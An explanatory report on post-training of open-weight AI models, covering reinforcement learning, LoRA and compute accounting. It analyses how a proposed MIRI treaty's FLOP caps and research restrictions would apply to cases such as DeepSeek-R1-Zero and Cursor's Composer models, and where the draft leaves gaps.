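# Limiting the Post-Training of Open-Weight AI Models and Commercial Fine-Tuning Services

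## What is post-training, and who can do it to a released model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. Post-training is any training done after a model's initial large-scale training. The developer does some of it before release, to turn a system that can only continue text into a usable assistant. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable chips can train the model further. The model they start from is called the base model, and the result is a derivative model. Anyone proposing to halt frontier AI development has to decide how much post-training of released models to permit and how to check that people stay within the limit.

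### Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more likely. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from a US company that sells model training, today's leading models have more than a trillion parameters and are pre-trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Post-training uses far smaller datasets and generally aims at narrower skills and habits.

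Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler kind of post-training. It still trains the model to predict the next token, but on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Someone must therefore already have good answers to train it on.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not require example answers. The model makes attempts, something scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The method suits tasks where checking a result is easier than producing it, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests.

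A single RL step begins with a task. OpenAI's guide to the technique uses questions about a fictional company's security policy, such as whether the company has a dedicated security team. The model must return a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation. It makes several complete attempts at the same question, each called a rollout. Then a grader, either a program or another model, scores every rollout. In OpenAI's example, half the score depends on whether the verdict matches the reference answer, and the other half on a second model's rating of the explanation from 0 to 1.

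Suppose there are four rollouts. Two have the right verdict and explanations rated 0.75 and 0.5, so they score 0.875 and 0.75. The other two have the wrong verdict and explanations rated 0.25 and 0, so they score 0.125 and 0. In a common version of the method, which Thinking Machines Lab used in its experiments, the software subtracts the group's average, here 0.4375, from each score, which makes the first two results positive and the last two negative. The update then changes the parameters to make the token choices in the first two rollouts more likely and those in the last two less likely, and the next step starts with new tasks. If all four rollouts had scored 0, every difference would have been zero and the update would not have changed the model, so RL of this kind needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

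Real runs repeat the step thousands of times. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts, for a total of about 5.3 million over the run.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. It needs a lot of memory because, besides the weights, the chips must hold a proposed change for each weight and running statistics about past changes, often at higher numerical precision. Thinking Machines Lab says full fine-tuning usually takes around ten times as many chips as running the same model.

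Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes most of that burden. Hu and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). The method freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. Where the model has a large table of weights W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + γBA

in which B and A are two thin tables and γ is a constant. Take a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows (the "rank" is then 16), the two together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% of the original. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, LoRA could cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three. The finished add-on, or adapter, is a small file that works only together with its base model.

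In RL, LoRA apparently loses very little quality compared with full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. In RL on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. In supervised fine-tuning, the two did equally well on small and medium datasets, and LoRA fell behind only when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store.

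The explanation is that RL extracts little information from each attempt. A rollout may be thousands of tokens long, but it receives only one score, which provides roughly one bit of information. Ten thousand problems with 32 rollouts each therefore provide at most about 320,000 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters has 3 million parameters in which to store them. The company predicts that LoRA could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results. It did not test this, and its RL experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters, so the case for LoRA on the largest open-weight models rests partly on this estimate of information. There is also some evidence that the two methods can produce different models even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) examined the altered weights in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* and found that the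 two methods produce very different structures.

LoRA matters to anyone who wants to limit post-training mainly because training with it takes only slightly more chips than running the model. An organisation equipped to run a large open-weight model is therefore nearly equipped to train it.

### Counting the computing

Regulators and researchers measure training by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the whole run. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and generating text takes about 2.

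Both rules come from counting the operations per parameter. When a model processes a token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model, using 2 more FLOP per parameter to pass the error to earlier layers and another 2 to work out how that parameter should change, for a total of 6. LoRA skips nearly all of the last step, so it needs slightly more than 4. Neither rule counts attention, the part of the calculation that relates tokens to one another, which can add substantially to the total when texts are long.

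The calculation counts only "active" parameters because most of the largest models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. TrustList's *Ergo* gives the figures for Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters, most of them in 256 blocks called "experts", and 55 billion active parameters. Each token uses 8 of those experts, plus one that every token shares.

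One RL step on Ergo with 512 rollouts, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, would use 5.12 million tokens if each rollout were 10,000 tokens long.

- Generating the rollouts: 2 × 55 billion × 5.12 million ≈ 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP.
- Updating all the parameters: 6 × 55 billion × 5.12 million ≈ 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP.
- Together: about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 1.7 × 10^18 with LoRA.

Repeating the step 10,400 times on Ergo with full fine-tuning would take about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting the grader. That is about 0.6% of the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that the research group Epoch AI estimates was used to train the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Longer rollouts, or more of them, would raise the run's compute in proportion.

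### Three routes to a derivative model

Post-training a released model requires the weights, a set of tasks, a grader, training software and chips. The software is free, and Hugging Face, whose website hosts most open-weight models, has a guide called *LoRA Without Regret* with simple instructions for reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments. Tasks and graders take skill and effort to make. The ways of post-training a model differ mainly in who owns the chips.

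**One's own chips.** The smallest version of Ergo, which stores each weight at low precision, is a 626-gigabyte download, and the most precise version is 2.22 terabytes. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. (Policy proposals also measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.) Eight H100s would barely hold the smallest version, leaving almost no memory for computation, and the most precise version would fill 28. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, which many companies and universities could afford but few individuals could. Smaller models need much less memory, and one with 8 billion parameters fits on a single chip. After buying the chips from a seller and downloading the weights from a hosting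 website, the owner can train the model without involving anyone else.

**Rented chips.** A cloud company rents out the machines by the hour, and the customer loads the weights and software and runs the training. This takes technical skill but no large purchase. It also involves the cloud company throughout the run, and the company has at least a billing account for the customer and a record of the chips and hours used.

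A **fine-tuning service** is a company that trains an open-weight or proprietary model on its own chips to a customer's instructions, so it necessarily takes part in every step. On OpenAI's platform, the customer writes a grader, uploads the tasks, picks a base model and starts the job, and OpenAI generates the rollouts and updates the model. The customer doesn't need chips or much knowledge of how to run them. LoRA helps make the business practical because one copy of a base model can serve many customers' adapters at once.

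This last route is the only one available for a proprietary model, and the owner can close it at any time. OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning platform. New users can no longer join, and customers' existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. A customer who builds on an open-weight model can move it elsewhere, since the same weights will run on rented chips or on the customer's own.

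### The strongest open-weight models in late 2026

The best open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored models on an index that combines many tests, then found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. These gaps grow every day until the next open release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

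Kimi K3.1 Pro is a product of post-training. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Moonshot built it on the earlier Kimi K3 with more RL on coding, financial research and long-running tasks, among other things. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active, so it uses nearly twice as much computing per token as Ergo.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The lag seems longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months as of October, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated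 four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concluded that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Results from Amazon (2026) also suggest that public tests understate the gap. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's unpublished software tasks, Kimi scored 58.6 and Fable 78.7, and on its longest tasks they scored 13.1 and 72.6. Amazon is promoting Ergo and is a large investor in Anthropic, so the exact numbers call for some caution. Closed laboratories may also have stronger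 unreleased models, which no public comparison includes.

### Why a halt would cover research, and why released weights are a hard case

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, wrote a draft treaty that would stop AI development short of superintelligence. It limits the computing that anyone may use for training. A limit on computing alone would weaken with time, because better algorithms and data keep raising the capability that a given number of FLOP can produce. The draft therefore also covers restricted research, which a regime monitors or bans because it advances general AI capability or undermines verification. Released weights weaken both parts of this scheme. The developer has already used the computing, in DeepSeek-R1's case about four times what the draft would allow for a new model, and everyone who trains the model further benefits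 from it. A government also cannot take the weights back. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that people can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely. An order to a hosting website would stop new downloads from that website but would not affect existing copies. A regime can still regulate the next round of training through the chips it runs on, the companies that sell it and the research that improves it.

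## What would a draft treaty forbid?

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would limit post-training in two ways. Article IV caps the size of a training run regardless of method, while Article VIII restricts research on training methods at any scale, so a project can comply with one article and violate the other. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as guesses that need more study.

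The obligations would fall on states, which the draft calls Parties. Each would have to stop companies and individuals in its jurisdiction from breaking the rules. An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would review training runs and update technical definitions. Its Research Controls division would decide which research to permit.

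### Definitions and thresholds

Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and its examples include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training a LoRA adapter would count because the adapter consists of parameters, but writing a better prompt would not, because it doesn't change any parameters.

The draft defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training". The definition also includes "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force", which closes a loophole. For example, training Amazon's Ergo on another three trillion tokens of ordinary text would take about 10^24 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. A company might describe this as more pre-training, but the draft would count it as post-training, for which the limit is ten times lower.

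The draft treaty sets three thresholds: a Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP, and a Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP for any training.

| Computing in the run | Pre-training a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Report, approval and listed techniques only | Report, approval and listed techniques only |
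| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and listed techniques only | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only the computing used in the post-training run counts toward the post-training cap. People could keep using DeepSeek-R1, even though its original training exceeded the Strict Threshold, and could train it further, up to the cap.

Trainers would count operations as performed or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast, would therefore save time without lowering the count. The paper estimates that 16 H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. At that rate, they would reach the post-training cap in about ten weeks.

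MIRI's reason for the lower cap is that nobody could stop people from using models whose weights are already public, "but it is feasible to prevent large modifications to them via post-training". It counts between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and expects many of them to have public weights by the time a treaty takes effect. It does not explain why the cap is 10^23 FLOP and not, say, 3 × 10^22. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (2025) acknowledges many uncertainties about how post-training compute affects performance.

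The exact limit matters more for released models than for new ones. MIRI recommends keeping AI capabilities below the current frontier as a precaution, because nobody knows how far above it the danger begins. The limit of 10^24 FLOP keeps new models well below the frontier, at least with today's algorithms. The strongest open-weight models are already only months behind the frontier, so keeping them below it depends mostly on the post-training cap.

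According to the notes on Article IV, the post-training cap is meant for models that predate the agreement, but the definition covers post-training of any model. A developer who pre-trained a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could add at most 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Since pre-training and post-training are separate runs, a new model could also apparently receive 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 10^23 FLOP of post-training, for a total 10% above the Strict Threshold.

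### Approval and the list of techniques

Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP starts, the government concerned would have to give the Technical Body a report containing all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the facility, must then approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. During training, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can pause the run if it sees worrying behaviour. Article XIII lets it test the finished model and use the results to revise the thresholds.

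The inspectors would also check the code against an AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved methods that the Technical Body maintains. Unlike a ban on named techniques, a whitelist forbids every method until someone approves it. The treaty text does not specify what the list would initially contain or whether it would be public. MIRI explains elsewhere that monitored runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, and that a newer algorithm would be evidence of illegal research. Companies have unpublished training methods, however, and the draft has no procedure for proving that a secret method is old enough to qualify.

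Article IV allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, if the Director-General of the Technical Body considers them safe and neither Council member objects. The exceptions can permit runs larger than the Strict Threshold, or give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a presumption of approval. The clause does not mention the post-training cap, so a medical company that wanted to use 2 × 10^23 FLOP to post-train a released model would have to argue that the power to waive the Strict Threshold also covers the lower post-training cap.

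The penalty for exceeding a limit could be severe. Article II directs the Parties to assume that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, and it makes no exception for a post-training run slightly over the limit. Article XII permits sanctions against projects with that aim and, as a last resort, military action, but any response must be necessary and proportionate. Ordinarily, a government that discovered an oversized run would have to report and halt it, and the run could resume only with the Technical Body's approval.

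### Restricted research

Article VIII would restrict research on better ways of training general-purpose AI if they would "significantly" advance a model's abilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing needed to build such a model. It also covers research on training outside monitored facilities, ways to get around the thresholds in Article IV, and better AI chips. The article contains no FLOP figure. The Research Controls division would class each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning monitored by governments, or prohibited. Governments would also have to prevent people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

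Scher and colleagues leave out a size limit because a small experiment can produce a method that makes every later run more effective. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for post-training, after two years 10^23 FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10^23 at the start, and the cap would have lost most of its effect. They worry most about sudden advances, such as a method that makes much better use of fine-tuning.

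It is hard to tell how much research the article would cover, because the authors' notes are broader than the clause. The clause includes the qualifiers "significantly" and "dramatically", but according to the notes, the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable, including advances in post-training algorithms.

Data raises a similar problem. Article II's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes data curation, data generation and reinforcement learning algorithms, and expressly covers post-training. Article VIII does not use that term and refers only to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". A team that wrote thousands of new coding tasks and graders for an old algorithm could raise a model's ability considerably. Research Controls would have to decide whether the tasks are a "method".

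### Four projects under the draft

The draft treaty would do little to restrict a hospital that fine-tunes a released model on its own records. Training Ergo on 100 million tokens of clinical notes would take about 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.3% of the Monitored Threshold, at which reporting begins. Reaching that threshold would take about 30 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning is an old method, so Article VIII would not apply, and the article encourages work on medical diagnostics anyway. The hospital's main constraint would be hardware, because clusters with more capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities.

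A student who devises a new RL algorithm on one machine would also be far below the thresholds, since a single H100 needs about 117 days to perform 10^22 operations. The legal problem would be Article VIII. Suppose the algorithm halves the number of rollouts that a small model needs to reach a given score. A twofold saving is less than the threefold gain that the paper treats as a normal year's progress, so it might not be "dramatic" under the clause, but it would be restricted under the notes. The student could ask Research Controls for a ruling, but nobody would yet know whether the saving carries over to large models. Nobody could run a test above 10^22 FLOP to find out, because the algorithm would not be on the whitelist.

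A ruling against the student would also cause difficulty for the supervisor and the journal. The paper suggests that governments begin with publication and funding, because most researchers want to stay employed and within the law. Article IX adds a secure way for people who make a restricted discovery by accident to report it.

A firm running large-scale RL with a known method would be limited by Article IV's compute cap rather than by Article VIII. To count as known, the method would have to be on the Technical Body's whitelist, even if every laboratory already used it. The run described earlier, which repeats DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps on Ergo, would take about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a quarter of the cap. The firm would have to hand over its code and data and wait for both countries' inspectors, but it could continue to about 44,000 steps of the same size before the run became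 illegal.

The draft is hardest to apply to fine-tuning services. Imagine 5,000 customers whose jobs take 2 × 10^20 FLOP each. Together they use 10^24 FLOP, as much as the largest legal pre-training run, but each job is only 2% of the reporting threshold. On the natural reading, each job is a separate run and the company has no obligations under Article IV. But a service can train many customers' LoRA adapters at once on a shared copy of the base model. If that counts as one "computational process", the company may be conducting one very large run. The draft does not specify which reading is right, or whether the customer or the company conducts the training.

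The company's chips would also be in a monitored facility, where Article VII requires operators to power them off if the Technical Body cannot get sufficient assurance that nobody is using them for prohibited training, so inspectors would need a way to tell thousands of small jobs from one large job split into pieces. The company would be at risk, too, if a customer used its service to test a prohibited algorithm, because governments must prevent help for such research, including hosting it.

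### What counts towards the cap

No clause adds up successive runs on the same model, so the cap, read literally, applies to each run separately. A trainer could do 9 × 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning, stop, and start another run from the resulting model. Inspectors could prevent this by refusing approval, but not for runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report. At the speed the paper assumes for 16 H100s, the owner of an unmonitored cluster of that size could do about 50 of these smaller runs in a year. They would total 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the cap, though reinforcement learning usually uses the chips less efficiently than this assumes.

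A government that wanted to treat a series as one run would have some support in the text. The examples in Article II include large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings, and curriculum training, in which a model goes through planned stages. Both suggest that a coordinated series can be a single run. The argument would be much weaker for a company that trained a model in March and returned to it in September with new data. Article V forbids owners from dispersing a large cluster or rotating chips between sites to escape monitoring, but Article IV has no equivalent rule against splitting a run.

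Whether rollouts count is easier to decide. The definition of a training run names reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play", in which a model learns from games against itself, and both require the model to generate attempts. The better reading is that this computing counts, but the draft never states it, and a trainer might argue that "training computation" means only the updates. In the Ergo example, leaving out the rollouts would raise the permitted number of steps from about 44,000 to about 59,000. The difference grows when a trainer discards most attempts. If the model makes 16 attempts of equal length at each task and trains only on the best, generation accounts for 84% of the FLOP. Using a large model as the grader would add more, and no provision covers that either.

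The draft does not address cases where generation and training happen separately. Someone could run a released model for a month, keep its best solutions, and fine-tune it on them later. The first step is ordinary use, which the treaty permits without limit. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) noted that laboratories could run models as part of a more complex training programme. The cost of doing so is falling quickly. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimated that the price of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 73 a year, although the estimates varied enormously with the level chosen. The study concluded that the conditions for models to generate their own improved training data are in place, but its data could not show whether laboratories are doing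 this on a large scale.

The same solutions could also train a new model from scratch. Article II defines pre-training as the run that first optimises a model's parameters, so this run would have a limit of 10^24 FLOP, ten times the post-training cap, even if a released model generated all the training data. Inspectors would see the data and could object, but no rule requires them to.

Successive runs can also be split among different trainers, forming a chain of derivative models. Five companies in five countries could each spend 8 × 10^22 FLOP on the previous company's published result. The last model would have received 4 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training, and no company would have exceeded the cap. Each government is responsible for the run in its own territory, but the draft makes nobody responsible for the total. It also has no register of derivatives and no rule against publishing their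 weights. The Technical Body would receive a report of each of these five runs and could work out the chain itself, but it would receive no reports of runs smaller than 10^22 FLOP. Combining two derivatives by averaging their weights is common, and may not count as a training run because it involves no optimisation.

### A general model tuned for coding

Article VIII exempts research on specific applications, provided that it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, but not coding. The exemption matters to a company that invents a better method for teaching models to code, but not to one that applies a known reinforcement learning method to coding tasks. Applying a known method is not restricted research, and the cap on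 post-training applies whatever the subject.

Such a company would have a weak case. Moonshot made the general-purpose Kimi K3.1 Pro partly by training its predecessor on coding and long-running tasks, and a method that improves a general model's coding may well work on other problems whose answers a program can check. Coding skill also contributes to AI research. In their notes on Article XIII, Scher and colleagues give automating AI research as an example of a task that would be specifically dangerous to train a model to do.

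However, the exemption names "scientific discovery" and "industrial automation", which are at least as broad as coding. The wording is also inconsistent. In one paragraph of Article VIII, the test is whether the work advances general capabilities towards superintelligence, while in the next it is only whether the work advances them at all. A modest gain in general reasoning could pass the first test and fail the second, so a company would need a ruling before it started.

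### Earlier drafts and other proposals

The November text is more permissive about research than its predecessor, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The earlier draft has the same three FLOP limits but restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capability or efficiency, without the qualifiers "significantly" or "dramatically". It also restricts training methods designed for consumer hardware and has no general exemption for specific applications. It would plainly have covered the student's algorithm, and probably also a successor to LoRA that let people train large models on fewer chips.

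Oversight of individual runs, by contrast, became stricter. The earlier version had no whitelist, and a run could go ahead if the authority had not responded within 30 days, unless the authority had said it needed more time. The November draft requires written approval before training begins and sets no deadline for giving it.

A simpler treaty might have only one ceiling. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an upper limit on the computing used to train an AI, which the signatories raise in steps as conditions allow. Its effect on released models would depend on whether the original training counts toward the limit. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, counting it would forbid even the hospital to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1, which passed that figure before its release. Excluding it would let anyone add ten times as much post-training as MIRI would allow. A separate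 cap on post-training avoids both results, but the treaty would have to define where one run ends and another begins.

Governments may be unable to enforce any such treaty against very small runs. *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post about a paper that compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which it can no longer be enforced. MIRI's draft in effect sets that point at 10^22 FLOP for training and does not define one for research.

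The thresholds have not changed since November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats them, and Scher and colleagues published the agreement in conference proceedings that July. As of 24 November 2026, MIRI had not announced a revised draft. If the treaty were in force, its members could fill many of the gaps in counting without a formal amendment. Article III allows the Technical Body to propose new technical definitions, which the United States or China could veto. In an emergency, the Director-General could lower the post-training cap immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries agreed to keep it.

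## How much can a released model be improved, and with how much computing?

The draft treaty's post-training cap would allow large gains on narrow skills. It would rule out the largest known commercial effort to improve an open-weight model, which used more than a hundred times the computing the cap allows. Published runs on released models range from about 10^19 FLOP, which costs around $20, to more than 10^25 FLOP.

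### What 10^23 FLOP buys

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). In the simplest form of RL, the model generates each token once, at 2 FLOP per active parameter, and trains on it once, at 6 FLOP. Each token then costs

8 × 32 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP

and 10^23 FLOP pays for about 390 billion tokens. That is 39 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens, or 16 attempts at each of 2.4 million tasks. DeepSeek used 5.3 million rollouts to train R1-Zero.

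In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano gave the same ratio. He said that training on a rollout takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, and blamed inefficient open-source software for the common belief that generation uses far more than training.

The estimate leaves out some computing because it ignores attention and assumes that the grader is a small program and that the trainer learns from every rollout. The 10,000 tokens must cover everything in the rollout, including the files and test results that coding agents spend much of a task reading, because the model has to process those tokens too. LoRA, however, would reduce the computing to about 6 FLOP per parameter and raise the total to about 52 million rollouts.

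Larger models and longer rollouts use up the cap faster:

| Base model | Active parameters | Rollouts of 10,000 tokens | Rollouts of 100,000 tokens | Rollouts of 300,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 39 million | 3.9 million | 1.3 million |
| Ergo | 55 billion | 23 million | 2.3 million | 760,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 12 million | 1.2 million | 400,000 |

The right-hand columns are the realistic ones for tasks that take an agent hours. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, rollouts in its coding tasks can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. At that length, attention takes up a large share of the computing, so the true numbers would be even lower. The cap is therefore much tighter for training a model to carry out long projects than for training it to answer mathematics questions.

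At the speed that MIRI assumes, reaching the cap takes about 28,000 H100-hours. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the total cost is a modest $70,000 to $84,000. Few RL runs come near that speed, because chips sit idle while slow rollouts finish, and DeepSeek's figures suggest a total cost more than twenty times higher.

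### DeepSeek's run would have been legal

DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that training R1-Zero took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. (The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It computes as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.) At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $202,000, and all the post-training that produced the finished R1 cost about $294,000.

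The model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong school students. Its base model has 37 billion active parameters, so if the rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, the training run took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That would be above the reporting threshold but only a sixth of the cap.

Counting chips instead of tokens gives a much higher estimate. If 512 H800s had run at full 16-bit speed for 198 hours, they would have performed 3.6 × 10^23 operations, more than three times the cap. The true figure is probably much closer to the token-based estimate, which implies that the chips ran at about 4% of full speed. At that efficiency, using the whole cap would take about 640,000 chip-hours and cost $1.6 million to $1.9 million. An inspector who knew only how many chips ran and for how long could not have told whether DeepSeek had exceeded the cap.

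However, DeepSeek started from a model that had never had this kind of training, and a model can probably gain that much only once. Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon now do extensive RL before they release a model. Someone who uses 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to train Kimi K3.1 Pro further would be adding to a much longer run, and should expect a smaller gain from that compute unless they have tasks that Moonshot lacked.

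### Composer 2 and 2.5

Cursor, a US company that sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trained Kimi K2.5 further to make Composer 2, which it released in March 2026. Composer 2.5 followed in May. Cursor built both models on the same released checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights.

Cursor first trained the model on more next-token prediction, using a large dataset that was mostly code. Most of this training used passages of about 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase extended them to 256,000. Cursor then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. Cursor calls the whole stage continued pre-training, but the draft treaty would count all of it as post-training.

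Cursor then used RL to train the model on software tasks inside copies of Cursor's own product, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Each rollout was a complete working session, in which the model might search a codebase, edit files and run tests. Rewards depended mainly on the quality of the solution, with smaller adjustments for style and a penalty for wasted effort on easy tasks. Cursor moved to harder problems as training went on. It updated all the model's parameters rather than using LoRA.

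Continued pre-training can make later RL more effective. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a test in which Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pre-training, followed by identical RL. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards after RL. A rule that limited RL but allowed unlimited next-token training would therefore leave part of what makes RL effective unrestricted.

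| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, March version | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench, harder version | – | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

Composer 2 improves on Kimi K2.5 most on Cursor's own test, which Cursor draws from its engineers' real coding sessions. Cursor's customers care about this kind of work, but Cursor also trained the model in that setting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, Moonshot itself measured Kimi K2.5 at 73.0, almost the same as Composer 2's score. Part of the gain in the table may come from the model learning to use Cursor's tools.

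Even so, the training closed a gap between open and closed models. On the March version of CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Composer 2 scored 3 points above it. Composer 2.5 also came close to the closed models of its time in outside testing. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that it scored 63 points on a combined index of coding agents from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for GPT-5.5 and 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 at their highest settings. It cost about a tenth as much per task as Opus.

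Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or draws out existing ones. Several studies have found that it mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve in some attempts. Cursor, however, saw improvement with RL in both the average attempt and the best of several. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems.

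Cursor has not published a FLOP total for either model, but it has said how the computing was split between the base model and its own training. In March, Lee Robinson, who leads product work at Cursor, wrote that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's own share at 85%. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, citing Cursor's chart, attributes 7.5% to Kimi K2, the earlier model on which Moonshot based K2.5, and 7.5% to K2.5 itself.

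Those shares are enough for an estimate.

- Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- If K2.5 took as much again, the base behind both Composers represents about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Cursor's three quarters of Composer 2 would then be about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 180 times the post-training cap.
- Its 85% of Composer 2.5 would be about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 340 times the cap.

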